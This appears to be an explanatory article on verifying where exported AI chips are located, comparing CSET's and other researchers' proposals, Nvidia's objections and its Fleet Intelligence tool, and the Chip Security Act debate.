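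Even $12.5 million a year is trivial for Nvidia, but it would be more than a fifth of the roughly $55 million that CNAS said BIS spends on export enforcement. The estimates also leave out the cost of the investigators who would have to follow up each anomaly. If the system covered two million chips and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, BIS would have 2,000 false leads.

The newest assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*, is less optimistic about money and expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote it for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in September 2026.

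### What CSET recommends

CSET judged ways of locating chips by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which included GPS, methods based on network connections, and signal timing. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviewed Feldgoise about the results.

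To compare the two methods, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario, so the result probably does not depend on one particular assumption about prices or smuggling rates. But all the scenarios come from the same model, so if it overestimates how often a smuggled chip can be detected from its replies or its failure to reply, they all share that error.

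CSET prefers centralised signal timing, with physical inspections to investigate the leads. Under its proposal, companies would start with any method that met the criteria. After a testing period, BIS could mandate the best method or let companies keep choosing.

CSET also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, verifying that it is there and reporting when it is not, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. This would address a weakness in the paper trail, where each seller knows about its own customer but nobody has to know who the later buyers are.

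CSET would have a third party certified by BIS own the landmark servers and the servers that collect the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip makers such as Nvidia or AMD set up the landmarks. That would probably be quicker, since the chip makers also write the firmware, but a company would then be producing evidence about whether chips it sold had been diverted. CSET's arrangement seems better for a permanent system, though a chip maker could reasonably run the trial.

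CSET thinks location verification would produce leads and force smugglers to spend money evading it, but that its net value is limited by "significant shortcomings" the debate has neglected. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays a Tech Times account of CSET's work, describes two of the shortcomings. Signal timing cannot show who is using a chip, and it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, so it cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. Parts of Johor are less than 20 miles from Singapore, so even a good result might not show whether a chip is in Malaysia or Singapore, though it would still rule out China.

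### Inspections and return requests

An inspector can do some things that a signal-based check cannot, for example count chips that are switched off. But inspections can fail, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case show. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of whoever meets them, look for tampered labels and test that the equipment works. A stronger check is to have a powered-on chip prove its identity with its key during the inspection, which is also the first half of a delay-based check.

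Video inspection costs less than a visit. An auditor can watch through fixed cameras or direct an employee around the building, asking for unscripted actions to show that the feed is live. Avellar and Grunewald rate both forms as only moderately effective, partly because AI can now generate a convincing false feed. They also cite nuclear inspections as a warning, because the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s partly through relying heavily on inspecting facilities. An inspector who visits only the listed data centres would similarly miss an unlisted one.

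Their most unusual proposal is the random return request. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central register and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would examine the chips and return them. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia processors), so a few extra removals should cause little disruption.

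Random sampling can detect large diversions with few requests. If a share *p* of a company's chips is missing, the chance that *n* requests hit at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. About 37% of Megaspeed's imported chips were unaccounted for in the Bloomberg figures. If the company could not produce any of those, ten requests would have had a 99% chance of hitting at least one. If a company had diverted only 1% of its chips, ten requests would have less than a 10% chance of hitting one.

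| Check | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | Meets all four CSET criteria |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Yes |
| Video inspection | Medium | No |
| Return or mail-in request | High | No |
| Signal timing | High | Yes |

The two assessments disagree about having owners mail in chips, assuming that CSET's "mail-in inspections" are much the same as return requests. CSET says the method is not secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an owner might send a replica or a relabelled chip, and propose training embassy staff to spot them. Here too, switching the chip on and checking its key would solve much of this problem. The register is a bigger obstacle, because BIS must know who has a chip to request it by serial number, and tracking resales abroad would require help from foreign companies and governments. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places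 such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

### Silent chips and false replies

Chips in transit, in storage or in air-gapped data centres cannot respond to location checks, so a regulator has to decide how long a chip may go without responding before somebody investigates. The unsigned proposal would require owners to report when they resell or retire chips, so that fewer missed responses would be unexplained.

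A false reply is a different problem, since it would make a missing chip look present. The calculation is valid only if the secret key stays in the right chip. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia keeps the key on the chip itself, where removing it would take highly specialised tools. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, think someone with physical access could potentially extract it. They propose identifying a chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead, and their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. That is promising, but a system for millions of chips would have to distinguish between nearly identical ones for years.

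Researchers agree less about how attackers could manipulate the timing itself. Dorsey writes that attackers can only add delay, which would enlarge the area where the chip might be and so attract suspicion. Avellar and Grunewald think a capable adversary might distort the measurements in either direction, or compromise a landmark. Dorsey's argument holds for the physical limit on signal speed, which no equipment can beat, but a calibrated estimate is more vulnerable to manipulation. IAPS expected the method to deter most adversaries but remain vulnerable to technically advanced ones. It thought a central register of chips would probably make large-scale deception impractical for most groups other than states. Those groups would include many of the brokers and shell companies in the known cases, but perhaps not a smuggling network with the Chinese government's help.

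### The right place but the wrong user

Supporters stress that a delay-based check protects the owner's privacy because it does not show what work the chip is doing. For the same reason, the check cannot detect whether a Chinese company is renting the chip remotely.

On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule restricting such rentals and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the usual round of public comment. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it has applied since 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule therefore also covers rentals through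 a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers that have American headquarters or parent companies. This requirement makes location checks more useful because more exports will now have a licensed destination to compare with the replies.

Enforcing the rental restriction will take different evidence, such as ownership records, contracts and logs of who used the machines. Avellar and Grunewald suggest closer checks on who owns the customers and audits of the computing capacity cloud companies provide them. They rate both as moderately effective, and the audits would be much more intrusive than timing a signal.

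## Nvidia's objections and its own location tool

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia executives over possible "tracking and positioning" features in the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia had just regained permission to sell in China. Transformer wrote that the Chip Security Act had probably contributed to their concern. Nvidia responded about a week later with a blog post in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the author as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. Reber was addressing both Chinese customers who feared that Washington could control their chips and American politicians who were considering such controls.

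### What the post argues

In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber objects to built-in controls that could disable a chip without its user's knowledge or consent. Nvidia's processors run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as data centres, so a remote shutdown could do great harm. Good security uses several layers of protection, so an attacker who gets through one still faces the others. A kill switch would be a single point of failure, because anyone who learned to operate it could shut down the chips that had it.

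Reber's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would have held a copy of each chip's key so that investigators could decrypt a suspect's communications. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the access system. Only one commercial phone included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes the Chip Security Act and has long opposed encryption backdoors.

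Blaze showed that users could keep Clipper's encryption while shutting the government out. This is nearly the reverse of the Center's account, which says the flaw let unauthorised people in through the backdoor. Clipper therefore also shows that people may get around a mandatory mechanism, a risk at least as relevant to location checks as the danger of hackers.

Reber also rejects the comparison between kill switches and the "find my phone" and remote wiping features on smartphones. He argues that the phone features are optional software under the user's control, whereas a kill switch wired into a chip would be a flaw the user could never remove.

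Most of this is an argument against kill switches, and Reber never directly discusses checking where a chip is. Kill switches had been a possibility earlier in 2025, since the bill as introduced called for a study that included ways to disable smuggled chips. But House drafters dropped that topic and added the kill-switch clause about three weeks before the post appeared. The CT scanners and self-driving cars would also fall outside the June 2026 text, which covers only chips meant for data centres.

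Reber's distinction between hardware and software is harder to apply to the bill. A ping-based check can run as a software update with the owner's full knowledge, so it is not a backdoor in Reber's sense. But Reber defends optional features, and a check required by law is not optional. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund, in *The Chip Security Act*, quotes Reber's sentence about software features in support of the bill but leaves out the word "optional". Nvidia could offer location software and oppose a law requiring it without contradicting the full sentence.

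### Security and privacy

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law raised more specific objections to the bill as introduced. It argued that American and allied customers buy the same chips as everyone else, so a flaw in the location mechanism could reveal where sensitive government and military systems are. Attackers might also use the mechanism to break in and disable the chips. Security teams would have to keep protecting the mechanism in older chips even after the export rules stopped covering them.

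The Center also worried about what the bill's study might lead to. It pointed to a 2024 proposal from RAND, a research organisation, for chips that could do only a limited amount of computing before the owner had to renew a licence. CNAS had proposed similar controls the same year. The Center argued that if Congress later required such a feature, hackers who learned to exploit it could shut down American chips everywhere.

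The CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check would use remote attestation, a function the chips already have. Nvidia markets this function to customers who want proof that a chip is in a secure configuration, and large cloud companies rely on it. The new software would add a location check to the attestation process. It would run separately from the AI work and could not read the data or turn the chip off.

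That is a good answer to the Clipper comparison, since Clipper's backdoor was meant to let the government read private communications, but a weaker one to the risk of ordinary software bugs. The Action Fund says the update would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities, but new code that answers outside messages can have flaws, and owners would have to open their firewalls to the landmark servers. The added risk depends on how much the software does, since a small program that signs a random number is easier to review than one that also reports on the chip's health. The Action Fund also overstates the bill in saying that it bans kill switches, because the clause only says that the Act does not require them.

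On privacy, the Action Fund points out that operators already monitor each chip's power use and temperature, and that power use can reveal when a company is training a model. An approximate location seems less revealing. The Action Fund adds that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This describes the reporting duty in the original bill, but that bill would also let Commerce verify locations itself and keep a register of chips. A foreign buyer could reasonably assume that the US government might see the data.

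### Whether companies can do it

In July 2025, trade associations including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and TechNet wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated, Transformer reported. According to the CAIS Action Fund, they also wanted the technology validated at "global deployment scale", and said that data centres cut off from outside networks could not comply.

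SIA (2026) renewed the objection on 3 March 2026, about three weeks before the committee voted. Its president, John Neuffer, opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". His objection applies more to the bill as introduced than to the text the committee later approved, which Commerce could satisfy with audits. Audits also solve most of the problem for disconnected data centres.

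The Action Fund calls the demand for global validation a Catch-22 because the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology. The complaint is fair, but many steps are possible between a prototype and a worldwide mandate. For example, a trial in a few dozen Malaysian and Singaporean data centres would show how often honest customers fail the check. It was reasonable to call the method "untested" at the scale the bill would need.

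The objection about time depends on what companies would have to change. Transformer notes that major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, so the original 180-day deadline would have been unrealistic for new hardware. IAPS has estimated that location checks on existing chips could take as little as six months to implement. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law expected extra components and higher power use to slow AI development, but a chip that occasionally signs a short message needs no new components and very little power.

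The industry's "potentially infeasible" objection is the weakest part of its case, largely because of statements attributed to Nvidia, an SIA member. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had gone further in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) gives his recollection of their reaction during technical discussions: "yeah, of course we can do this."

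The only evidence for that conversation is the word of Foster, one of the bill's sponsors. He said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. It is also unclear how much the representatives thought they were agreeing to. It is much easier to build software that reports which country a chip is in than a system that a well-funded smuggler cannot fool.

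### Whether buyers would leave

The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, says tracking requirements could make American chip companies less competitive. Foreign customers who think Washington is watching their chips might turn to a Chinese supplier such as Huawei. The H20 inquiry suggests that this fear has some basis, since Chinese regulators were suspicious of Nvidia's chips before Congress had required any tracking.

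DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues more narrowly that companies may have valid commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but that a government mandate would give buyers the impression that Washington was tightening its control over American AI technology.

Supporters reply that refusing to track chips would also reduce sales. If BIS cannot tell whether chips sent to Malaysia stay there, it has to restrict sales to Malaysia or tolerate smuggling, and restrictions encourage buyers to look for Chinese alternatives. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick published by Senator Tom Cotton's office (2026), the bill's lead sponsors conceded that no tool is foolproof but said that new methods to prevent diversion would "open new markets".

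Six companies made a similar case to congressional leaders in June 2026. They predicted "increased sales, faster export approvals" and larger transactions, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Supporters also say that companies could sell sensitive chips to countries like Malaysia or Indonesia without fear that the chips would be sent on to China, NBC News reported.

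Both sides are forecasting, and neither offers sales figures comparing tracked and untracked chips. The threat from Huawei seems limited in the short term. Transformer described Chinese chip makers in 2025 as far behind in quality and scale, so buyers who wanted the best hardware had few alternatives. They will have more as Chinese chips improve.

The supporters' forecast of faster approvals will hold only if BIS treats location checks as a reason to approve. The November 2026 rule gives it more opportunities to do so by requiring licences for more exports. An exporter that could promise continuous proof of location would have a stronger application.

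Most of these parties have a financial reason for their position. Nvidia is paid for a chip when it is first sold, whether or not someone smuggles it later, and it wants to keep its foreign customers. The Action Fund quotes David Sacks, as White House AI czar, saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". The trade associations represent companies that would have to pay for compliance. Firms that sell tracking tools would gain customers from a mandate, so their endorsements are no more neutral than Nvidia's opposition.

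### From an option to a requirement

In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own location tool, three months before the SIA called such mechanisms potentially infeasible. Fleet Intelligence is optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

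Nvidia's tool assesses location from server telemetry (the routine readings that a machine sends about itself) and communications latency (the delay in a message), according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Ping-based checks also use latency. How well the tool would resist a smuggler would depend on who controls the computers that time the messages and whether the chip signs each reply with its own key.

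Nvidia began to make the tool mandatory for some cloud companies in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. They would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

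Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the company would keep checking customers' sites in person. That coverage is substantial for a year-old tool, but Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. The software is free. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) expects the new compliance measures to matter particularly to Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore.

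This is hard to reconcile with the distinction Reber drew in 2025. Fleet Intelligence is still software, and customers still know about it, but a neocloud in Singapore can no longer treat it as optional. If location checks alone were enough to drive buyers to Huawei, Nvidia's own policy would do so too. Nvidia could reply, as DQIndia does, that customers will accept a supplier's condition more readily than a foreign government's. But that difference is much smaller when the supplier tells customers to collect the evidence for the same government's auditors.

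Pressure from Congress probably influenced the timing of the announcement. ABC News' *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance* (2026) reported that it came the day before Huang was due to begin appearing before lawmakers. In the announcement, Nvidia endorsed legislation to give the new limits on remote rentals a firmer legal basis. On smuggling, it said only that it looked forward to working with Congress and the administration.

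### Huang's change of position

On a trip to Taiwan in 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer. Within days of the Super Micro charges in March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Lutnick to investigate whether such remarks by Huang had misled officials and influenced their decision to license Nvidia's sales to China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

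Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He told Scott, the chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But Huang also expressed "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers do not send the chips to China, and did not believe that Megaspeed had done so, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

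In his more cautious written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) writes that, to the best of his belief, Nvidia never made a restricted sale to a buyer it thought was sending chips on to China or planned to. This claim is about what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if customers had diverted a very large number of chips. Nvidia's belief matters legally because a seller's liability for a later diversion depends on what it knew.

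On location verification, Huang wrote that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. He added that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together. He neither supported nor opposed the Chip Security Act in the written statement, but the bill's sponsors could use his point about the limits of what one company can do.

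### A company's policy and a law

Scott opened the hearing by asking whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia's new policy and the June 2026 version of the bill differ on this question, and the table compares them.

| | Nvidia's policy | The bill |
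|---|---|---|
| Covers | Neoclouds outside the United States | Exported data-centre AI chips, whoever makes them |
| Method | Fleet Intelligence | Audits, company attestations, signal timing or another approved method |
| Who can change it | Nvidia | Commerce, within limits set by Congress |
| What BIS receives | Results that customers produce for its audits | Reports of failed checks, if Commerce requires them |

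Nvidia's policy applies directly to smugglers who set up cloud companies as fronts, but not to shell companies that buy from resellers and may never deal with Nvidia. It also does not affect chips from competitors such as AMD.

Nvidia can also relax its policy if customers complain or a competitor offers chips without the same condition. A law would bind its competitors too, which would remove part of the commercial risk of acting alone. At present, if a large customer's chips stop responding, Nvidia might have to choose between protecting the account and alerting BIS. A law could remove this conflict, for example by having a certified third party run the checks, as CSET proposes.

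Nvidia's policy is stricter than the bill in one respect, because it requires an electronic check where Commerce might accept an audit. Nvidia can also apply it without waiting for Congress or for up to a year of rulemaking. If the bill passed, Commerce could accept Fleet Intelligence as a way to comply. Neoclouds already using the tool might then notice little change. But Commerce could extend the checks to the buyers that Nvidia left out, and Nvidia would no longer have the final say on what counts as a failed check.
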